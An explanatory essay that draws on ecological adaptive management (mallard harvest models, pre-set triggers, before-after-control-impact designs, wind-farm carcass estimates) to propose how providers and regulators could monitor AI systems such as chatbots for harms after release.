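# Adaptive management from ecology as a model for monitoring AI after deployment

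## What is adaptive management, and what is a trigger?

Adaptive management is a way of running a project whose effects nobody can predict with confidence. Managers monitor the effects and use what they learn to reduce their uncertainty and change how they run the project. Ecologists developed the approach for fisheries, forests, dams and hunting seasons, where an agency often has to decide long before it has good evidence. For instance, it may have to approve a wind farm before anyone knows how many bats the turbines will kill. Companies that release artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a comparable problem, because some harms show up only after the public has started using a system. A few researchers have proposed that AI regulators borrow from environmental practice.

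Adaptive management was developed at the University of British Columbia. The ecologist C.S. Holling edited *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* in 1978. In 1986 his colleague Carl Walters published *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources*, which US duck managers still cite. Both books addressed a weakness in ordinary environmental assessment. *Decision-making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (Nie and Schultz, 2011), a report on US public lands and wildlife, explains that an agency usually predicts what a project will do, plans some mitigation (action that avoids, reduces or compensates for harm) and goes ahead, without necessarily revising anything when the predictions turn out wrong. Adaptive management adds monitoring and adjustment, then repeats the whole sequence.

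Suppose an agency runs a dam on a salmon river. Its managers first set a measurable objective, such as the number of salmon spawning downstream. They write down how each available pattern of water releases should affect that number. Where experts disagree about how the river works, they write down what each account predicts. They then choose a pattern, release the water and count the fish. They give more credence to whichever account better predicted the count, and choose the next year's releases accordingly.

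Adaptive management differs from trial and error because it uses a written prediction. Someone working by trial and error also changes course after a failure but, without a hypothesis to test, learns little about the cause. Nie and Schultz, following guidance from the US Department of the Interior, warn that trial and error can make matters worse. A manager who does not know why the fish are declining may try one remedy after another without addressing the cause.

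Adaptive management can be active or passive. In the active form, managers treat their decisions as experiments. They might try different releases on several comparable rivers, keep a similar river that the project does not affect as a control, and accept a worse result this year to know more later. In the passive form, managers do whatever looks best given current knowledge and learn from the results. Passive management is cheaper and far more common, but without a study design it is harder to tell what caused a change.

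### Learning from the mallard count

The best-known working example of adaptive management is a program for managing the hunting of mallards, the most heavily hunted ducks in North America. *Accumulating evidence in ecology* traces the program to a dispute in the 1960s and early 1970s over how strict the hunting rules should be. Some biologists thought hunting deaths were largely "compensatory", meaning that many of the ducks shot would have died that winter anyway, so moderate hunting did little to reduce the population. Others thought the deaths were "additive", meaning that each one was a further loss. Decades of reanalysis did not settle which view was right.

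In 1995 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, which sets the national framework for duck seasons, began accounting for the disagreement over hunting deaths in its procedure instead of waiting for it to be resolved. The agency's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2000) describes the four models it built of the mallard population of central North America. Two models assumed that hunting deaths are additive, meaning they add to natural deaths, and two assumed that they are compensatory, meaning they are offset by fewer natural deaths. Within each pair, one model assumed that crowding strongly limits breeding and the other that it does so weakly. Each model received a weight of 0.25, meaning a one-in-four probability of being correct.

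Every spring, aerial surveys count the ducks and the prairie ponds on which they breed. Each model has already predicted the duck count, given the previous year's population, ponds and hunting. The Service then revises the weights by Bayes' rule:

$$w_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{w_i \, L_i}{\sum_j w_j \, L_j}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of model $i$ before the count, and $L_i$ is the likelihood, or how probable the observed count would be if model $i$ were correct. To estimate the likelihood, the Service runs each model 10,000 times with random errors in the surveys and the harvest, and checks how often the results fall close to the observed count. The sum in the denominator makes the updated weights add up to one.

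| Hunting deaths | Effect of crowding on breeding | 1995 | 1996 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Strong | 0.25 | 0.655 | 0.609 | 0.922 |
| Additive | Weak | 0.25 | 0.345 | 0.384 | 0.078 |
| Compensatory | Strong | 0.25 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| Compensatory | Weak | 0.25 | under 0.001 | 0.007 | under 0.001 |

In the 2000 update, for example, the estimated population had fallen from 11.8 million to 10.5 million, as one would expect if a crowded population breeds poorly. Before the count, the model with additive deaths and strong crowding was about 1.6 times as probable as its weak-crowding counterpart (0.609 against 0.384), and afterwards it was about 11.8 times as probable. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives 7.4, so the observed count was roughly seven times as likely under strong crowding as under weak crowding.

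That shift changed the hunting rules. Each year the Service computes which rule would give the largest long-run harvest, averaging over the models by weight and discounting any harvest likely to leave the population below a goal of 8.7 million. A population thinned by hunting recovers more easily if crowding strongly limits breeding, so the strategy for 2000 was substantially more permissive than the one for 1999. In the table setting out the 2000 strategy, the Service prescribed a "moderate" season for 7 million mallards and 3 million ponds, a "liberal" season for the same number of mallards and 3.5 million ponds, and no season for fewer than 4.5 million mallards. In the Mississippi Flyway, one of four migration corridors, a liberal season meant 60 days and six ducks a day, compared with 30 days and three ducks a day under the "restrictive" rule.

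The agency describes the method as passive, since it picks the best rule for the current weights and does not vary the rules to learn faster. Its lessons have also proved less secure than the table suggests. A single count in 1996 removed nearly all the weight from the compensatory models. But Bayes' rule only divides belief among the listed models, and the calculation assumes that one of them is correct. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2006), the agency revised the models extensively in 2002 to correct an apparent bias. The hypothesis of additive deaths had looked almost certain five years before the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *AHM Report 2005* (2005) put the evidence for it at 58 percent, a figure the report described as equivocal.

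Ecologists call this deeper kind of revision, in which managers question the models and objectives themselves, double-loop learning. *Double-Loop Learning in Adaptive Management* uses the duck program as an example because previously unobserved environmental conditions raised doubts about its models. Since 2022, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024), the agency has used an integrated model for these mallards and re-estimates the degree of compensation every year. With 6.6 million mallards in the 2024 survey, the recommended season for 2025 was still liberal. The conservation group Ducks Unlimited expects the same recommendation for 2027–28 even though mallards are down, and reports that scientists attribute the decline more to drought and lost habitat than to hunting. A falling count therefore does not automatically lead to tighter rules, because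 the response depends on how much managers believe hunting contributes to the decline.

### Monitoring without a trigger

Monitoring a species does not by itself protect it. The Christmas Island pipistrelle, a tiny bat found only on that Australian territory south of Java, was common in the 1980s. From the 1990s onward, researchers with ultrasonic detectors recorded its calls in fewer and fewer places, and in 2006 the Australian government listed the species as critically endangered. By early 2009 perhaps 20 bats remained, and biologists were urging the government to capture some for breeding. The government agreed in July. In August, a team found a single bat, failed to catch it, and recorded its last call on August 26. The International Union for Conservation of Nature declared the species extinct in 2017.

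The monitoring documented the decline while there were still bats to save. But nobody had decided beforehand how far the numbers could fall before captive breeding had to begin, so people had to reconsider the question after each new survey. Researchers never established what was killing the bats, but a breeding program could have gone ahead without that knowledge.

A trigger is a rule, set in advance, that commits managers to a specific action if a measurement reaches a threshold. Nie and Schultz summarize it as "if this, then what" and collect examples from US land and wildlife plans. Four of them break down as follows.

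| Plan | Measurement | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plum Creek habitat plan (private timber land) | Stream temperature | A rise of 1 °C with timber harvest | Revise or add protections along streams |
| Pinedale Anticline gas field, Wyoming | Mule deer population | A 15 percent decline | The land agency chooses from a list drawn up beforehand, such as buying out leases or improving habitat |
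| Rocky Mountain National Park elk plan | Condition of vegetation | No improvement over the baseline after five years | Further measures, such as more fencing, fertility control and possibly wolves |
| Tongass National Forest timber program, Alaska | Timber harvest | 100 million board feet in two consecutive years | Plan logging on more land, including some roadless areas |

The baseline in the elk plan is the state of the vegetation before the program began, and the park judges any change against it. A trigger can also loosen restrictions, as in the Tongass example. Plans also differ in how firmly they commit an agency to a particular action. At Pinedale, the agency promised to take some action from a list, which left it a good deal of discretion. Whether anyone can enforce such a promise depends on how the agency wrote it.

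A trigger's threshold is the number at which it fires, though people often call the whole trigger a threshold. Ecologists also use the word for a point at which an ecosystem changes abruptly. Managers rarely know where that point lies, so they have to choose a number, which is partly a judgment about how much risk to accept. It is also a statistical problem when monitors find only a fraction of the harm. Nie and Schultz point out that legal limits, such as the population level at which a species qualifies for protection, make poor triggers on their own because a species is usually in crisis by the time it reaches them. They suggest an earlier "yellow-light" trigger that slows a project or adds mitigation, with the legal limit as the red light.

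A major reason to fix the response in advance, rather than let managers decide after seeing the data, is that agencies like discretion, and "adaptive management" gives them a respectable reason to ask for more of it. In 2001 the legal scholar Holly Doremus warned that agencies could use the term as a smokescreen for avoiding their duties. She recommended that the parties negotiate commitments beforehand, while they are calm and don't yet know whose side the data will support.

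### Contingency plans and learning

A trigger does not make a plan adaptive in the full sense. Nie and Schultz examined eight cases and judged that "contingency planning" or "adaptive mitigation" described most of them better than adaptive management did. In such a plan, the agency says it will buy out leases if the deer decline. The plan has no control area and no rival hypotheses, so if the deer recover, nobody will know whether the buyouts helped. Often it also doesn't explain how the result will alter later decisions. The legal scholars J.B. Ruhl and Robert Fischman call this watered-down version "a/m-lite".

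The criticism is fair, but it can obscure how useful a good contingency plan is, and one would have helped the pipistrelle. A trigger guarantees a response, while competing predictions and a suitable comparison produce knowledge, and a program can do either without the other. The mallard program does both, since its table fixes a rule for every combination of ducks and ponds and the Service recalculates the table as it learns. Even there the commitment has limits, because the agency noted in 2000 that actually closing the season would depend on social as well as biological considerations.

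### Releasing an AI system

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights (unrelated to the mallard weights). A developer sets them by training the model on huge quantities of text and other data, then trains it further to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. Deployment means putting the model into real use, and post-deployment monitoring means measuring the system and its effects from then on.

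A hosted model runs on computers that its provider controls, so the provider can restrict it, replace it or switch it off for everyone. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can copy, modify and run the model. The developer cannot recall those copies. Providers of hosted models also update them often and change the instructions, filters and tools around them, so the system may change while it is being monitored.

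Developers test models before release, but they miss rare harms because tests cover far fewer conversations than public use does. If a harmful response occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a developer who runs 10,000 realistic test conversations has about a one-in-ten chance of seeing it. If the public then holds ten million conversations a day, it will occur about a hundred times a day.

Testing misses other harms because they depend on conditions outside the laboratory. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, observe that people keep putting general-purpose models to new uses, which bring new risks. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, describe feedback loops, as when an algorithm's forecasts of house prices influence those prices. They also note that a small defect in a widely used model can appear in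 many products at once. A developer cannot fully reproduce such effects in advance, just as an engineer cannot observe a dam's effect on salmon before the dam is built.

A trigger for an AI deployment could be a contingency plan or part of a learning program. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a contingency plan. If the average toxicity of a model's output exceeds a set limit after safety training, the system blocks that version, restores the last one that passed and reruns the tests, and a safety lead must approve the fix. This trigger has all three parts. It would protect users even if no one learned why toxicity rose.

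To also learn why harmful answers had increased, the provider would need competing explanations to test. Perhaps an update has made the model too compliant, or perhaps a new group of users has begun making more harmful requests. The provider could give the update to a randomly chosen half of its users and write down beforehand what each explanation predicts. Harmful answers should rise only in the half that received the update if the update is the cause, and in both halves if the users have changed. Crossing the threshold could trigger the same rollback in either case, but the provider would also know whether to retrain the model or look at who is using it. This would be active adaptive management, and it should be easier here than in ecology, because a hosted service can randomize its users far more easily than an ecologist can find matching rivers.

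### Earlier proposals to borrow the idea

Reuel and Undheim explicitly adopt "adaptive governance" from environmental policy. The term is broader than adaptive management, which concerns how a particular project is run, because it covers the institutions that make and revise rules. They assign tasks such as monitoring, financing and training to governments, industry, academia, civil society and citizens. They also propose standing committees inside government and scheduled revisions of AI laws. For monitoring, they suggest tracking "key metrics" but do not choose any, and they give no worked example of a trigger.

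Reuel and Undheim come closest to a trigger when they criticize the European Union's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. They object that better algorithms could make that number obsolete, and say the law could have named criteria for revisiting it. The Act is less rigid than they suggest, because it allows the European Commission to amend the number, but that power falls short of a rule about when to amend it.

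Kolt and colleagues recommend the principles of adaptive management by name, in a short passage calling for feedback-driven institutions that can respond to new information. They find that four governance frameworks from the United States, China and the European Union all provide for change, but none specifies what information would prompt it. They do not think this is necessarily a defect, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency have inherent limits, and open-ended standards that leave room for a regulator's judgment may work better on balance.

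That is a serious objection to governing AI by triggers alone. It is weaker against a trigger for a single deployment, which covers the harms its drafters can foresee and leaves everyone free to act on the rest. The record of US land agencies also counts against relying on discretion, since some kept the flexibility of adaptive management but neglected the learning and the caution. And Kolt and colleagues themselves argue that when harm spreads through connected systems, the damage from delay can multiply while the burden of acting early often grows only in proportion. A regulator then has little time to argue about whether the evidence is strong enough, and a number agreed beforehand would shorten the argument.

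## How can anyone tell that a project, or an AI system, caused the harm?

Even when people agree on a number in advance, they can argue about what caused it to change. If deer decline around a new gas field, the operator can blame a hard winter. If people report more loneliness after a chatbot's release, the developer can reply that loneliness was rising anyway. To settle the argument, someone has to estimate what would have happened without the gas field or the chatbot.

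Ecologists usually do this with a before-after-control-impact design, or BACI. They measure the affected site and a control, both before and after the project begins, and subtract one change from the other:

$$\text{effect} = (I_{\text{after}} - I_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Here $I$ is the average count at the affected ("impact") site and $C$ is the average count at the control site. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences.

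Suppose a dam's license includes a trigger that fires if salmon decline by 15 percent, and that a similar river nearby has no dam.

| River | Salmon per year before | Salmon per year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dammed | 1,000 | 900 | −100 |
| Undammed (control) | 800 | 1,000 | +200 |

A before-after comparison shows a 10 percent decline, which is too small to set off the trigger. But salmon on the undammed river increased by a quarter, or 200 fish, perhaps because of good conditions at sea, so the estimated effect of the dam is −100 − 200, a loss of 300 fish per year. In a drought, both rivers could lose fish, and a before-after comparison would attribute the drought's losses to the dam. Comparing the two rivers only after construction would also be misleading, because the dammed river used to have more fish.

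The subtraction assumes that good conditions would have added the same *number* of fish to each river. If good conditions would have raised both counts by the same *percentage*, the dammed river should have reached 1,250 fish, and the loss is 350. A plan should therefore state which assumption it will use, and do so before the data come in.

### What makes a good control

A control site needs the same weather, food supply and diseases as the affected site, but the project must not affect it. These requirements conflict because the nearest site is usually both the most similar and the most exposed. For example, deer that leave a gas field may move into a neighboring control area. Subtracting the control area's change from the gas field's would then count those deer twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. The deer monitoring at the Pinedale gas field relied on a flawed control.

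A single control is rarely enough. Any two rivers will sometimes diverge for reasons unrelated to a dam, and with one control nobody can distinguish that divergence from the dam's effect. In *On beyond BACI*, Underwood (1994) called conclusions from single-control designs "illogical". He recommended comparing the affected site with several controls to see whether it changed more than the controls differ among themselves. This approach can also detect a project that leaves the average unchanged but increases the variation.

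Several years of data from before construction show whether measurements at the sites normally rise and fall together. With a short baseline, one odd year can distort the comparison. In a Dutch wind farm experiment, starlings roosted beneath one of the test turbines during the only baseline year but not afterward, which probably made the measure being tested look better for daytime birds than it was. The choice of later years matters too. *Cautions on using the Before-After-Control-Impact design in environmental effects monitoring programs* reanalyzed nine years of data from one experiment and found that the conclusions changed with the number and arrangement of the years after the impact.

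### How large a change can a noisy count reveal?

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if that effect is real. Researchers conventionally aim for 80 percent power while accepting a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. For a yearly count, the smallest change that meets both standards is approximately

$$\Delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\; s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\text{before}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{after}}}}$$

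where $s$ is the standard deviation (the typical spread of the count from year to year) and each $n$ is a number of years. The 1.96 holds false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 brings the power up to 80 percent.

Searchers at El Ruedo, a wind farm in southern Spain, found an average of 23 dead birds a year, with a standard deviation of 9 (May, Hernández Gómez and colleagues, 2026, *Efficacy of Painting Wind Turbine Blades as a Mitigation Measure*). With five years of counts before a change and five after, deaths would have to fall by about 16 birds a year ($\Delta$), or 69 percent, for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall. Detecting a 20 percent fall with the same probability would take about 60 years of counts before the change and 60 after.

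Controls remove the variation that sites share, but each control also adds random variation of its own. Subtracting a single equally noisy control therefore reduces the noise only if its correlation with the affected site is above 0.5 (a correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together). With $k$ controls and a correlation of $\rho$ between every pair of sites, the standard deviation of the difference is $s\sqrt{(1-\rho)(1+1/k)}$. The table gives the smallest detectable fall for a wind farm like El Ruedo, assuming a correlation of 0.7 with control farms of the same size.

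| Years before and after | No control | One control | Four controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 90% | 69% | 55% |
| 5 and 5 | 69% | 54% | 42% |
| 10 and 10 | 49% | 38% | 30% |

The three-year figures are optimistic because the formula assumes that researchers already know the standard deviation. A trigger set at a 15 percent decline, like the one for deer at Pinedale, could also produce false alarms. If it compared two five-year averages of counts as noisy as El Ruedo's, without a control, it would fire about 27 percent of the time when nothing had changed. And when a small study finds no significant harm, there may still have been harm that was too small for the study to detect.

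### The black blade at Smøla

An experiment on the Norwegian island of Smøla shows the strength of the design and the weakness of a small sample. Smøla has 68 wind turbines, and some of the island's many white-tailed eagles fly into the blades. Laboratory work with kestrels had suggested that painting one of a turbine's three blades black would make the spinning rotor easier for birds to see by reducing its blur.

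May, Nygård and colleagues (2020), in *Paint it black*, tested the idea on four turbines, with four neighboring turbines as controls. Trained dogs searched for carcasses for seven and a half years before the painting in August 2013 and for three and a half years after. The team left out willow ptarmigan, a kind of grouse that tends to hit the tower instead of the blades.

| Turbines | Carcasses before | Carcasses after |
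|---|---|---|
| Four painted | 11 in 351 searches | 6 in 290 searches |
| Four controls | 7 in 345 searches | 18 in 289 searches |

The number of carcasses found per search fell by about a third at the painted turbines but tripled at the controls. If the painted turbines had changed as the controls did, searchers would have found about 28 carcasses there instead of 6. The team estimated a 71.9 percent reduction using a statistical model that also allows for differences between turbines and between years.

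Much of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the rise at the control turbines, which May and colleagues could not explain. Different people and dogs searched after the painting, and bird numbers may have changed, but either should have affected the painted and control turbines alike. The painted blades might also have driven birds into the neighboring turbines, but the team compared the controls with other unpainted turbines on the island and found no sign of this.

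Searchers found six dead eagles at the painted turbines before the painting and none afterward. They also found none at the control turbines afterward, so comparing the two groups can't show that the paint saved eagles. The claim rests on the before-after comparison alone.

May and colleagues warned against reading too much into four pairs of turbines. A rough calculation from the carcass counts shows that two more dead birds at the painted turbines in three and a half years would have left the result just short of conventional significance. The published margin of error, 62 to 79 percent, also looks much too narrow, because the standard error reported for the same model implies a range of roughly 19 to 94 percent.

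Later trials have given mixed results. A South African team painted a blade red on four turbines and found an 83 percent reduction in bird deaths. The Dutch trial painted seven turbines and found no significant effect, although its searchers recorded 436 dead birds, about ten times as many as the Smøla analysis used. The review *Bird collisions with wind generators in China* described the evidence from outside Norway as inconclusive. The El Ruedo trial, with four painted turbines and 16 controls, then found a 74 percent reduction. Searchers found five dead birds at the painted turbines, against about 18 expected. Deaths fell among small birds and large waterbirds, but there was no significant reduction among birds of prey, which had benefited most at Smøla. Black paint probably works in some places, and an operator who adopts it should keep counting dead birds.

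### What plays the control's part for AI?

The provider of a hosted model can create a control group in two ways that are rarely open to ecologists. It can split users at random, or it can release a feature in stages and draw lots for the order, so that people still waiting serve as the control for people who already have it. Medical researchers call the second method a stepped-wedge trial. Providers already stage some releases to limit the damage from a bad one, but unless the order is random, the early users may differ from the late ones.

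Randomization matters because people who choose a product differ from people who don't. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, so users could be lonelier than non-users even if chatbots had no effect. A random split puts about equal numbers of lonely people in each group.

Researchers must still decide what the control group should do instead, as a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab illustrates. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot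 and compulsive use.

The first version of the paper, in March 2025, reported that people with a voice chatbot ended up slightly less lonely than people with a text chatbot, after adjusting for time spent. A revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reported no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions. Heavier use still correlated with worse outcomes, whichever version of the chatbot people had. But participants chose how much to use it, so this comparison was not randomized, and loneliness may have caused the heavier use.

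Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial could estimate the effect of having one only by comparing participants before and after, with no control group. Loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could account for both changes.

A much larger French trial in 2026 included the missing control group (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*). The researchers asked half of the 12,365 participants (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*) to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. Those assigned to the conversations became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the control group, reported more depressive feelings and ate more dinners alone.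 They still rated the conversations as pleasant, so a provider that tracked only user satisfaction would have missed the harm.

*Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, the plan the team had published that January, set out competing predictions, much as the duck managers did. Conversations with AI might help people cope and make them more sociable, or they might encourage brooding and replace human company. The results fit the second prediction. According to the plan's power calculation, a trial with about 4,000 people in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, where the standard deviation is now the spread between people. The same formula gives a detectable effect of about 0.22 for a comparison of two of the three chatbot versions in the OpenAI and MIT trial, before adjusting for how lonely people were at the start.

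The French trial is limited because participants reported their own compliance, and because a daily personal conversation held at the researchers' request may differ from ordinary use. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead took AI away. They recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks, and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Software blocked more than 30 assistants.

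Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. That group also saw more people in person, and some said they asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot. Given the standard error, the true difference in loneliness could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations. Participants also knew how long they had gone without AI, which may have influenced their answers. Still, two trials with opposite designs produced results that point in the same direction.

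Other trials have found no effect on loneliness, but they made different comparisons. In a trial of 296 students described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), two weeks with a supportive chatbot reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared chatbots that sought a relationship with the user with chatbots that avoided one, and found no discernible difference in emotional or social health after a month. Both results are compatible with the French one, because a chatbot can be no worse than a journal or another chatbot and still be worse than an evening with friends. A trigger such as "if the product increases loneliness" therefore needs to specify what the product is being compared with.

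### Where AI controls fail

Randomized trials assume that treating one group does not affect the other. Social technology often violates this assumption. Suppose a chatbot raises its users' loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations and their friends' loneliness by 0.04, because the users call less often. If the control group consists of those friends, the trial will measure an effect of 0.06 and miss the harm to the friends. Fraud is a harder case because the victim of an AI-written scam may never have used the model. A provider could compare how often users with and without a feature try to write scams, but it could not find the victims by tracking its own users.

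One remedy is to randomize whole towns or schools, so that most of a person's friends are in the same group. This reduces statistical power, because people in one town resemble each other and experience the same local events. If 1 percent of the variation in loneliness lies between towns, a million users spread evenly over 20 towns provide about as much information as 2,000 people chosen independently. Even a provider with an enormous user base may therefore have an effective sample size closer to that of an ecological study.

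Finding people without prior exposure is also difficult. Nearly half of the participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial already used ChatGPT's text version at least a few times a week. People in the French control group kept their existing AI habits, so the trial measured the effect of extra personal conversations, not the overall effect of using AI. If a provider withholds its own chatbot from a control group, people in that group may use a competitor's instead.

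Experiments that take AI away from people solve part of this problem. Zhao and colleagues point out that an experiment that introduces people to AI can study only new adopters. In their own withdrawal trial, loneliness fell more among people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer, while hours of daily use made no difference. Reliance may build up over years, and a month-long study of new users would then miss it. But two weeks without AI cannot restore friendships that lapsed over several years, so a withdrawal experiment may also understate the harm.

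When everyone already uses some model, the natural control for a new version is the previous one. This comparison can catch a bad update, but it can hide a slow decline. If each of five updates raises the rate of some harmful behavior by 4 percent, a trigger set at 5 percent above the previous version will never fire, even though the rate rises 22 percent overall. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly warned of a similar problem in 1995, in which each generation of researchers takes the depleted fish stocks of its youth as normal. Also comparing every version with a fixed baseline, such as the rate in a named version on a named date, can reveal a slow decline.

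The most persistent difficulty is that some effects take longer to appear than a trial lasts. A trial of two to four weeks can detect a change in mood or in dinners eaten alone, but it is probably too short to show whether a teenager learns to make friends or a profession loses its skills. In the deactivation trial, the two-week group reported feeling more competent and independent than the control group only at a follow-up two weeks after the trial ended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists small samples and a lack of long-term studies among the main limits of the evidence on AI and mental health.

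Longer studies have followed people who chose for themselves how much they used chatbots. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Greater chatbot use predicted more loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but the study found no significant effect of chatbot use on later connection. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) twice surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and linked sustained companionship to less human contact and lower well-being.

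A provider could run a longer randomized trial by withholding one feature, such as a chatbot's memory of past conversations, from a small random group for a year or more. This would estimate the feature's effect, provided the group did not find it elsewhere. But no provider can keep a random part of the population from using any AI. To study harms such as a nationwide rise in loneliness, researchers would have to compare places that adopted AI at different speeds. Those places will differ in many other ways, which is also a problem when ecologists compare rivers.

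## How is a trigger set when most of the harm goes unseen?

The painted-blade trials could work despite missed carcasses because they compared one group of turbines with another. If searchers find a third of the dead birds in each group, the percentage difference between the groups is still correct. But a trigger that limits how many animals a wind farm may kill requires an estimate of the total, including the deaths that nobody saw.

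### From carcasses to deaths

A dead bat can go uncounted because it landed in a crop where nobody searches, a scavenger took it before the next search, or a searcher walked past it. The detection probability, $g$, is the chance that a death is counted. Suppose 40 percent of dead bats land on searched ground, half of those are still there at the next search, and searchers spot 60 percent of what remains. Then $g$ = 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the count includes about one death in eight.

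Operators estimate $g$ by experiment. The *Wheatridge Renewable Energy Facility I Wildlife Monitoring and Mitigation Plan* (2020), written for a 100-megawatt wind farm in Oregon, describes a typical routine. Every season, staff put out the carcasses of at least ten large birds, ten small birds and ten dark mice, which stand in for bats, and record how long each one lasts. In separate trials, a supervisor hides carcasses just before a routine search, without warning the searchers, and counts how many they find. A model of how far carcasses fall from a turbine gives the share that lands on unsearched ground.

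The simplest estimate of the number of deaths, $\hat{M}$, divides the number of carcasses found, $X$, by the detection probability:

$$\hat{M} = \frac{X}{g}$$

Dividing six carcasses by a $g$ of 0.12 gives an estimate of about 50 deaths. This estimate can be far off in any one year, and it is no help when searchers find nothing, because it is then zero whatever the value of $g$.

The chance that searchers miss every one of $M$ deaths is $(1-g)^M$. Dalthorp and Huso's US Geological Survey report, *A Framework for Decision Points to Trigger Adaptive Management Actions* (2015), gives the example of 150 deaths with a $g$ of 0.01. Since $0.99^{150}$ is 0.22, searchers would find no carcasses 22 percent of the time. If $g$ were 0.75, they would find none only 1.6 percent of the time even with three deaths, so an empty search would be good evidence that few animals had died. The table applies the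 same formula to other values of $g$, most of them from the range that Dalthorp and Huso consider realistic.

| Kind of search | $g$ | Deaths needed before the chance of finding none falls below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive searches for eagles | 0.8 | 2 |
| Intensive searches for bats | 0.3 | 9 |
| Searches for bats on roads and turbine pads only | 0.08 | 36 |
| The example with 150 deaths | 0.01 | 299 |

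Reports of harm from AI have the same weakness. If one in a hundred victims of AI-written scams tells the model's provider, the provider has a 22 percent chance of hearing from none of 150 victims. Automated classifiers that scan conversations for harm also miss cases. They flag some harmless conversations too, whereas people searching for dead bats seldom report one by mistake.

### A limit on the total

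In US wildlife law, "take" means killing or harming protected animals, and a wind company can get a permit for a limited amount of it. Dalthorp and Huso designed three triggers for permits that last for decades. The permit in their main example allows 60 deaths over 30 years, an average of two a year. They write $T$ for the permitted total, $\tau$ for the permitted yearly average and $M$ for the true number of deaths so far, which nobody knows.

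The long-term trigger compares the estimated total with the permitted total. Bayes' rule, which the duck managers use to weigh their models, here assigns a probability to every possible number of deaths, given $g$ and the carcasses found so far. Dalthorp and Huso then calculate $M^*$, a number chosen so that the true total has a probability of no more than $\alpha$ of being higher. The trigger fires when

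$$M^* > T$$

In other words, it fires once the probability that the farm has exceeded its limit is greater than $\alpha$. The operator must then avoid all further deaths for the rest of the permit, perhaps by stopping the turbines whenever the wind is below 6.9 meters per second. (Bats fly mostly in light winds.)

The two sides have to agree on the significance level, $\alpha$, before monitoring begins. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, $M^*$ is as likely to be too high as too low. A smaller $\alpha$ makes $M^*$ larger and the trigger more cautious. Dalthorp and Huso show the drawback of that caution with one simulated permit. They let deaths occur at random, at an expected rate of two a year, and set $g$ at 0.3 for the first three years and 0.08 after that. By chance, deaths ran somewhat above the expected rate, and the true total exceeded 60 in year 25.

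| Significance level $\alpha$ | Year the long-term trigger fires | True deaths by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26 | Just over the limit of 60 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 39 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 30 |

With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the trigger fired a year too late to keep the farm within its limit. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, it fired when the farm had used only half its allowance, and the operator would have spent the remaining 20 years under the strictest restrictions. The farm's underlying death rate was acceptable throughout.

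This was a single run, but large batches of simulations showed the same trade-off. If many farms kill an average of exactly two animals a year and nobody intervenes, about 47 percent of them will exceed the limit of 60 by chance. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, about 10 percent of farms killing at their permitted rate exceeded it. But among farms killing at or below that rate, the trigger often fired an average of about eight years earlier than with $\alpha$ at 0.5.

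### A limit on the rate

With only the long-term trigger, a farm could reach its 30-year limit on deaths in the first five years. Dalthorp and Huso therefore add a short-term trigger, which fires when the number of carcasses found over three years is too high to be consistent with the permitted rate.

The calculation starts from the farm's true average rate of $\lambda$ deaths a year. The number of deaths in three years has an average of $3\lambda$ and follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events that occur at a steady average rate. Searchers find each carcass with probability $g$, so the number they find of a given number of deaths follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin. The total number of carcasses found therefore also follows a Poisson distribution, with an average of $3g\lambda$.

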